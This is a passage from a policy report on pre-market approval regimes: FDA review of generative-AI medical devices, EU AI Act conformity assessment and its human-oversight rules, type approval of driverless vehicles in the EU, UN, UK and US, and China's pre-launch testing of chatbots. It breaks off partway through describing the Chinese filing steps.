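A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures and remained committed to safe and effective devices. But the FDA conceded part of the argument in a September 2025 request for comments, Medical Device Network reported. It noted that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions.

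### Devices built on generative models

Paige Prostate gives one of two answers and a location, so a few hundred slides are enough to estimate how often it errs. A program that drafts radiology reports may word the same finding differently each time, and any sentence could contain a mistake. By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device built on generative AI. It had granted several of them "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers and priority review but does not allow the device to be sold. Software for drafting radiology reports received the status in November 2026, according to its maker's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

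In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that it was not guidance. The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A program that explains a diet leaflet would rank low, and one that adjusts a patient's insulin without human approval would rank very high. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to its three existing device classes.

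The FDA is also considering whether to evaluate generative AI-enabled devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors. Examiners cannot ask a student about every possible patient, so they test a sample of the student's knowledge and then observe supervised practice. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. Benchmark tests would cover clinical knowledge, safety, communication and how well the device handles new situations. The maker would then confirm that the device works in realistic conditions, for example by using past patient records, running the software in the background without affecting care, or conducting a randomised trial.

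The comparison with doctors has limits. A student who passes the examination probably also knows many things the examiners didn't ask about, but this is less clear for a language model. The second stage would therefore matter a great deal, and the FDA has not decided when past records would be enough.

Many device makers will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model developed by another company. Under the proposal, the FDA would assess the finished device and not the underlying model, so the device maker would be responsible for something it cannot fully inspect. One suggestion is that the model's developer could submit a confidential file directly to the FDA, which device makers could cite in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a maker of drug capsules that gives the FDA its recipe without revealing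 it to the drug company. But the file would be voluntary, and a developer with millions of other customers may choose not to submit one. The developer could also update the model at any time, which a device maker's change control plan could hardly anticipate. The FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect such updates and respond.

The agency has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One pilot, TEMPO, already lets companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring, but that current standards are too loose and vendors do not always keep their products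 working well. Unless monitoring improves, accepting more uncertainty before sale would benefit manufacturers more than patients.

Patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading risk by an AI system's independence and the consequences of its use, but asks the agency not to treat software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

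This disagreement matters for calls for an "FDA for AI", because the existing FDA starts from what the maker says a product is for. The developer of a general chatbot can avoid review by not offering it as a treatment, even if thousands of people use it as one. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 that nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey had used a model for mental health.

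## The EU AI Act: documentation, self-assessment and notified bodies

Like American device law, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, starts from what the maker says a product is for. If that intended purpose makes a system high-risk, its provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must show before sale that the system meets a list of requirements. For most high-risk systems, the provider does the checking itself, and no authority has to approve the result.

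These duties do not apply yet. The first were due to begin in August 2026, but that July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules that already apply.

### Which systems are high-risk

One group is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product's own law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A program that stops lift doors closing on a passenger counts, but one that only decides where an empty lift waits does not, unless its failure could hurt somebody.

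Annex III of the Act lists a second group of high-risk systems by use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but the same underlying model is not when a company uses it to write advertisements.

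A provider may decide for itself that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because the system only converts CVs to a common format. The provider must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

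### What the provider must show

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems:

- Article 9: the provider looks for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from misuse, and reduces them. It tests the system before sale against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.
- Article 10: training and test data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must check them for bias.
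- Article 11: the provider writes a technical file before sale.
- Article 12: the system automatically keeps a log of events.
- Article 13: the instructions tell buyers how accurate the system is and where it may fail.
- Article 14: people can oversee the system while it runs.
- Article 15: the system is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

The AI Act's articles set no pass marks. Suppose a recruitment program wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 qualified men and 80 of every 1,000 qualified women. Article 10 requires the provider to look for such a gap and take steps to reduce it, but no article limits the gap that may remain. The FDA's special controls for Paige Prostate also set no minimum score, but the FDA itself decides what is acceptable. Under the AI Act the provider usually decides, and an authority may disagree later.

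Article 14 is the most detailed attempt in the Act to turn human control into a design requirement. The provider must build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the buyer to apply, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online guide to the Act, summarises the aim as letting people monitor, interpret and override the system. The person in charge must be able to:

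1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For the recruitment program, this means a recruiter should be able to see why an applicant ranked low and move her up the list. The stop button matters more for a program that runs pumps at a waterworks, where cutting the power could do damage. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

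An assessor can confirm before sale that an override exists, but not that anyone will use it. For example, a recruiter who has to confirm 400 rejections in two hours has 18 seconds for each. The Act makes the buyer responsible for choosing overseers with enough training and authority, so whether oversight works depends mostly on what happens after the assessment.

### The technical file

The file is the main evidence in either assessment procedure. Annex IV of the Act sets its minimum contents:

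- the system's intended purpose, version, hardware and instructions for use;
- how the provider built it, including the main design choices, what the system optimises for, and any components from other companies;
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the measures for human oversight and cybersecurity;
- the testing methods, the test data, and the measures of accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, with test logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
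- known limits, including accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes;
- the risk management process, the technical standards applied, past and planned changes, and a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The required documentation does not include source code or weights. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which assessors have to accept. The signed and dated reports could help establish in court what a company knew about a fault and when. A provider that assesses itself does not send the file to anyone, but keeps it for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

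### Two procedures

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the legal text as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the simpler procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) meets the Act's standard. It checks its technical file against the requirements and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system.

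The other procedure involves a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. The provider chooses the body and must declare that it has not made the same application to another one, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most lenient. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body's access can widen during the review.

The notified body first reviews the quality management system and the technical file. Where its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly remotely. It can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run suitable tests of its own.

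Access to the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, is harder to obtain. The notified body must need it to assess the system, have exhausted all other reasonable means, and make a reasoned request. Trade-secret law still applies. A body could therefore test a face recognition program on its own photographs early in a review, but could examine the model itself only if those tests didn't settle whether the system meets the requirements. This order protects developers, but the body may spend weeks on black-box tests before seeing the evidence that could explain a strange result.

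If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which can carry conditions and lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products. If the system fails, the body must give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data fall short has to retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body audits the provider periodically and may run more tests or visit the premises where the provider develops the system.

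The table shows who needs which procedure.

| System | Example | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | Software that identifies faces in a crowd | A notified body, unless the provider qualifies for self-assessment and chooses it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law | Software that finds tumours in scans | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

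A biometrics provider can assess its own system if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. According to the Act's text on activeMind.legal, the main cases in which the provider must use a notified body are when no standard or substitute Commission specification exists, when the provider has followed a standard only partly, and when the relevant part of a standard carries an official restriction. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body instead of a private one.

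Products follow the assessment procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product. Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The amendment also makes the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces parts of the Act, responsible for pre-market tests of some high-risk systems. The rule covers those that need outside assessment and that either come from the developer of the underlying general-purpose model or form part of a very large online platform. It mostly excludes AI in products, so it will chiefly affect biometrics. The Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf but collect their fees directly from the provider. The Commission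 can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Critics of internal control object that the company that wants to sell a system also decides whether it passes. High-risk systems can do serious harm, so by Carnahan and Phelps's test for a maker's own declaration, the case for self-assessment depends on whether authorities can punish the seller and remove the product. The Act allows both, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But authorities can't act until someone notices a fault, and a rejected job applicant, for example, seldom learns that a program misjudged her.

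The Act limits outside review "at least in an initial phase" because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, and software that screens applicants or borrowers poses different kinds of risk. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states' governments object.

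The 2026 delay has strengthened this argument about capacity. The European Union justified the delay partly by the late arrival of standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Sending every recruitment and credit program to notified bodies would have made the shortage worse. The argument is weaker against the more modest reform of requiring providers to lodge their technical files with an authority before sale. That would need no new certifiers, and inspectors could at least examine a sample.

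The delay in the standards affects companies differently. A biometrics provider with no standard or substitute specification to follow has to go to a notified body. The maker of a recruitment program still assesses itself, but has only the Act's general wording to work from. The recruitment company needs the standard more, because nobody else will check its interpretation before sale.

Notified bodies that already assess products may also assess the AI in them if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. In their applications, they specify the technology as well as the product, using separate codes for systems that process text, systems that process images, and generative AI. If enough qualified bodies apply, these codes partly address Scherer's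 doubt that expertise in one kind of AI carries over to another.

### Source code and inspections after sale

National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, can ask for the technical file of any high-risk system and the data used to develop it. Article 74 of the Act sets a stricter rule for source code. An authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. It must keep the code confidential.

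The article does not mention model weights, so an authority relying on this power alone could be granted access and still be unable to explain a modern system's behaviour.

The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. It can order a company to provide access to a system and explain it. During an inspection, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that refuses to submit faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

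### Trying a system out before sale

Scherer wanted companies to test uncertified systems in a closed environment, but the AI Act allows two kinds of supervised trial, both of which can involve the public.

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Every member state must have access to at least one by 2 August 2027, and the AI Office may open another for the systems it supervises. The company can use the authority's written report on the trial as evidence in its conformity assessment. Authorities will not fine a company for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for damage to others. Scherer's proposal would have gone further and spared developers strict liability for harm during approved tests.

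Real-world testing also takes place before sale, but outside a sandbox. A bank, for example, could try a new credit program on actual applicants and compare its decisions with those of its staff. The provider needs an approved plan and normally has six months to run the test. It must obtain participants' informed consent, except in some police work. Participants can withdraw, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so the bank could not leave a rejected applicant without a remedy.

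This kind of testing originally covered only Annex III systems. The 2026 amendment extended it to many AI products and lets member states allow it for others, including machinery.

### When the system changes

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about relevant changes in advance, and the body decides whether to repeat the assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. A provider that assessed its own system decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment.

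The Act treats planned changes much as the FDA does under its predetermined change control plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described and assessed beforehand do not count as substantial modifications. A recruitment program could retrain monthly on new applications within limits stated in its technical documentation, but adding video interviews would probably require a new assessment.

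A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system becomes its provider. The same happens if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk use, and the original developer must then supply documents, disclose known faults and give technical access for testing. The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so developers of general tools have an incentive to include that restriction in their terms.

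Systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Scherer left open how updates would affect his own proposed exemption, whereas the EU has a rule, though much depends on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

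### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to assess, so the Act sets separate rules for its developer. According to the news site Arab48, the developer must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These further duties apply even if the developer releases the model under an open licence.

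Developers of the most advanced AI models do not need approval before releasing them. Those that sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to give the AI Office a safety and security report when they put a model on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code. Companies that have not signed must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

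If a company builds a high-risk product on one of these models, the model's developer must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the company needs. American device makers have no such right under the FDA's discussion paper, which suggests only a voluntary file from the model's developer.

Once a model is available, the Commission may demand documents and information under Article 91. It may evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts. Unlike a national authority under Article 74, it does not have to exhaust other tests before asking for source code. It can order the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious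 cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and within weeks the Commission first used them to request information from AI developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests shortly after several leading developers had disclosed security incidents. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August.

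Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information from the Commission, which it dates to 29 August. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

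The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. It is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had not said which models it would test there.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen's view that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Act leaves that decision to the company, and the Commission can intervene only afterwards.

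## Automated vehicles: approval by scenario, test track and road

The EU regulates road vehicles more strictly than general-purpose models. Under a system called type approval, a national authority must certify a new vehicle design before the maker can sell vehicles of that design. The AI Act leaves cars almost entirely to this older body of law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended type approval to vehicles that operate without a human driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

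The driving system must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning more risk to passengers and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At that rate, 1,500 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would cause about two deaths every three years. A maker may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle adds no risk.

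Test driving alone could not confirm such a low rate before sale. A hundred test cars running day and night would need more than eleven years to drive 10 million hours. The authority therefore combines several kinds of evidence.

### What the maker submits

The maker first describes the driving system and its operational design domain, the conditions the system is built for, such as the type of road, area, time of day, light and weather. The authority tests only situations that can arise within this domain, which limits the assessment as the intended purpose does under the AI Act. A shuttle built for city streets in daylight needs no motorway test, but it must detect when dusk or fog takes it outside its domain and then perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", stopping in the safest place available.

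The maker's documents fall into three groups. A short information document becomes part of the approval. The authority also receives a fuller package on the system's functions, sensors and safety design, and must keep it available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle ends. The maker keeps its hazard analysis, test plans and test results, which may contain trade secrets, but inspectors can read them on its premises. No group expressly includes source code or weights, although the maker must outline the software's structure and explain how it processes data if the system keeps learning.

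People have less control here than under the AI Act. Passengers must be able to ask the car to stop. If the maker's safety plan includes a remote operator, that person can order a stop or approve a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, but cannot drive the car. Safety therefore depends mostly on the driving system.

### Auditing the company

The authority audits the maker as well as the vehicle. The maker must show that it has working procedures for designing and testing the system, tracking faults and updating cars already on the road. If it passes, it receives a certificate for its safety management system, valid for up to three years. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, lists this certificate among its preconditions for approval in *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle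 can lose its approval too.

The assessors then spot-check the safety argument for the vehicle itself. They might trace one hazard, such as a blinded camera, from the maker's analysis to the software that handles it. They also feed false electrical signals into the system to imitate a broken part and watch how the car responds.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

Simulation lets a maker try situations that are too dangerous or too unusual to stage, such as a child running out between parked vans in fog. The results are useful only if the simulated car behaves like the real one. The maker therefore has to write a "simulation handbook" that makes the case for its simulator:

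1. It states what it will use the simulator for, what the simulator leaves out, and how closely the results must match reality.
2. It looks for errors in the program, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and varies the inputs to find out which ones matter most.
3. It compares simulated runs with real ones, for example on the car's position and speed and the moment it begins to brake.
4. It estimates the remaining uncertainty and allows a safety margin for it.

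Suppose a manufacturer stages 30 emergency stops on a track, simulates the same 30, and finds that the real car always travels further before stopping, by up to 0.8 metres. If a simulated car stops half a metre short of a pedestrian, the real car might have hit her. A simulated stop two metres short is much better evidence that the real car would also stop in time, at least at speeds and on road surfaces like those on the track.

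The authority reads the handbook and may run physical tests to check the simulator, but the maker decides how closely the two must match and has to justify that choice. Under the regulation, the authority must also not substitute its own judgement for the maker's on whether the simulation team is competent. A more serious problem is that simulation is most useful for rare events, for which the maker has the fewest real runs to compare. The regulation reduces this risk by forbidding approval on simulation alone and requiring the authority to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

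### Scenarios and pass conditions

The physical tests use scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events with defined speeds and distances. Track tests include keeping in lane, following another vehicle and avoiding obstacles. On public roads, the car has to deal with junctions, roundabouts and roadworks. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road curvature, so a maker cannot prepare for a single known run. These are some of the pass conditions:

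| Scenario | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian in plain view crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at any speed up to 60 km/h |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstacle | Reduce the speed of impact by at least 20 km/h |
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision |
| A manhole lid or small branch lies in the lane | Brake no harder than 5 m/s² |

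The condition for hidden pedestrians is lenient. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit a person at 30 km/h and still pass. The condition for manhole lids guards against unnecessary braking, since a car that stops suddenly for harmless objects may be hit from behind.

The most precise rule concerns a vehicle that cuts in front of the automated car. The car must avoid a collision if the time to impact, at the moment of the cut-in, is longer than

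t = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, and β is the car's maximum braking, set at 6 m/s². The car needs v²/2β metres to lose that speed, and dividing by v converts this distance to a time. The formula also adds ρ, the 0.1 seconds the car needs to start braking, and half of τ, the 0.3 seconds the brakes then take to reach full force, because they work at about half strength during that time.

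If a van doing 40 km/h pulls in front of a car doing 100 km/h, the closing speed is 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, and t is 1.64 seconds. The car must avoid the van if the van pulls in more than about 27 metres ahead and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the gap is smaller, the formula does not require the car to avoid a collision.

For a bus with standing passengers, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s² in this scenario, since harder braking could throw people to the floor. This increases the critical gap to about 60 metres. A human bus driver would probably brake harder than that to avoid a crash, so the formula sets a lower standard for the automated bus.

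The regulation also has two ethical rules for cases where the system cannot avoid endangering someone. The system may not weigh lives by people's personal characteristics, and it may not prioritize protecting its passengers over protecting people outside the vehicle. None of the listed track or road tests covers either rule, so the authority would have to check compliance through the maker's documents.

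### Reporting and the move to larger numbers

After approval, the maker must notify the authorities without delay of any collision that causes an injury needing medical help. It has a month to report certain other events, such as a car driving outside its domain or failing to reach a safe stop. Every year it must also show that the vehicles perform as well as the pre-sale assessment indicated. Authorities can use these reports to correct an approval based on a poor simulation, but only after the cars are on the road.

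Type approval lets a company sell a vehicle, but each member state still decides where and how driverless vehicles may operate. The EU has also capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each type. The Commission planned to write the rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024, but it began lifting the cap only in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted it first for self-parking cars, which move very slowly and only in parking areas.

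MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, planned to build about 500 driverless shuttles in 2026, according to its *Europe's first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026). TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move* reports that Volkswagen expects German approval for driverless service in Hamburg by 2027. In June 2026, 17 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, agreed to coordinate tests across borders, according to Euronews' *Robotaxis are coming to Europe* (2026). Committees of the European Parliament have since backed a draft law under which member states would recognise one another's authorisations for testing and using automated vehicles. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*.

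Mutual recognition saves companies from repeating the same tests in every country, but it also spreads any mistake one authority makes. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, raised this concern about Tesla's hands-off driving system, which is not driverless. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objected that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow the system across the EU based on one national approval.

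### The United Nations rules and Britain's Act

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Like the EU regulation, they combine an audit of the maker's safety management with simulation, track tests and road tests. The maker presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft avoided a single numerical measure of performance. The January draft required the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation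 on automated driving systems*.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a maker approved in one country can sell in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement but took part in the vote under the other treaty, which leaves each country to put the rules into its own law. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works.

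Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at improving road safety overall, but it sets no numerical limit. A government minister authorises each type of vehicle, and a named company remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of commercial driverless services from spring 2026.

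Whether a system passes can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose all drivers together cause ten serious crashes per 100 million kilometres, while sober, attentive drivers cause six. A system that causes eight would beat the average driver but fail the British and UN tests. The EU definition refers only to "a manually driven vehicle", and the maker sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful drivers. A maker seeking EU approval therefore has more room to choose an easy comparison, although the authority can reject it.

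### The American approach

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards the government sets under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some vehicles and tests them after they go on sale. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the maker must recall it.

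No US federal standard measures how well an automated system drives. A company can fit such a system to an ordinary car and deploy it without NHTSA's approval, although some states, including California, require a permit. Some federal standards assume a human driver, so a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025 NHTSA promised to process exemptions faster and began work on rewriting those standards.

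The American approach relies on finding faults on the road, so since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In December 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles after some had driven past stopped school buses. The company could fix the fault with an update instead of calling in the cars, but the fault had endangered children before anyone identified it.

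### Why vehicles are easier to certify

Regulators of automated vehicles have three advantages that regulators of chatbots lack. First, driving is a bounded task, so an authority can list most of what a car has to do. The EU definition covers steering, speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Second, the main harms are deaths, injuries and damage, which authorities can count per hour or per kilometre. Third, decades of accident records show how often human drivers cause these harms. There is no similar record of how often human advisers give lonely or suicidal people harmful advice, so it would be hard to decide how much better than a human adviser a chatbot ought to be.

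A test track also gives the authority a closed environment, where a soft dummy can stand in for a pedestrian and the car's sensors will respond to it in much the same way.

### Rare events

A car can pass every listed scenario and still fail in a situation the list doesn't cover. In October 2023, another driver's car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise did not properly disclose the dragging to regulators at first. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash. The EU regulation also requires a car to aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident, so following that rule alone would not have prevented the injury.

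The EU treats its list of scenarios as a minimum. Makers must generate more from traffic data and from experts' analysis of what could go wrong, and they should not limit themselves to values already recorded in databases. They must also cover component failures and, for vehicles that depend on remote help, a lost connection. An expert might well have asked what happens if somebody is trapped under the car. But the maker writes these extra scenarios and the authority only samples them, so the result depends heavily on the maker's imagination and honesty.

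Reporting after sale helps with unforeseen events, because the maker must describe significant new hazards when it changes the system to address them. The 1,500-vehicle cap also limits how many cars can share an undiscovered fault. The EU will depend more on the quality of the tests as it raises the cap.

### Software updates

An update meant to make a car drive more smoothly through roundabouts could also make it slower to detect cyclists, especially if the maker retrains a neural network that handles both tasks.

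The EU regulation ties approval to a software identification number. The car's event recorder must show which version was running during a collision or emergency manoeuvre, so investigators can tell whether problems began with an update. A separate UN rule requires the maker to assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, to return to the authority.

Scenarios make it fairly easy to recheck a system after an update, since a maker can run its whole collection in simulation overnight and repeat only a few tests on the track. This is a good way to catch updates that break something the car could already do. It is weaker if the maker trained the system on the same scenarios, because the car may then do well on them without driving better elsewhere. The authority can run its own tests with different speeds and positions, but only if the maker recognises that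 the update matters and reports it.

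## China: testing chatbots before public launch

In mainland China, a company must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. Officials question the chatbot before they accept the filing, and a national standard sets numerical pass marks. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets developers release general-purpose models without anyone's approval, and its articles contain no numerical pass marks.

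The duty comes from interim rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. On paper it looks light, because the rules refer to a 2022 procedure for recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick the next video in a feed. Companies complete that procedure within ten working days after launch. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that regulators had built a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI. It drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, one of whom said that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

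### Who must file

The rules cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that the rules sometimes also covered products sold only to businesses.

A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model must file nationally, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that advises on the Chinese market. A company that only sends requests to another company's filed model completes a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. DeepSeek's chatbot had completed its filing by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). A start-up that builds a travel planner on DeepSeek's online service would only need to register. If it downloaded DeepSeek's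 weights and retrained them on hotel reviews, it would probably have to file.

China had 302 filed generative AI services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026, plus 955 applications registered locally. These totals do not show how many models or companies China has, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) points out. They also give no pass rate, because the regulator publishes only successful filings.

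### From application to filing number

Accounts of the procedure differ, and it has changed often, but it usually runs like this:

1. The company completes the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. It consults its provincial CAC office informally, then submits its documents and opens test accounts for the officials.
3. Officials question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hires outside agencies to do this.
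4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again.
5. The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a press report.

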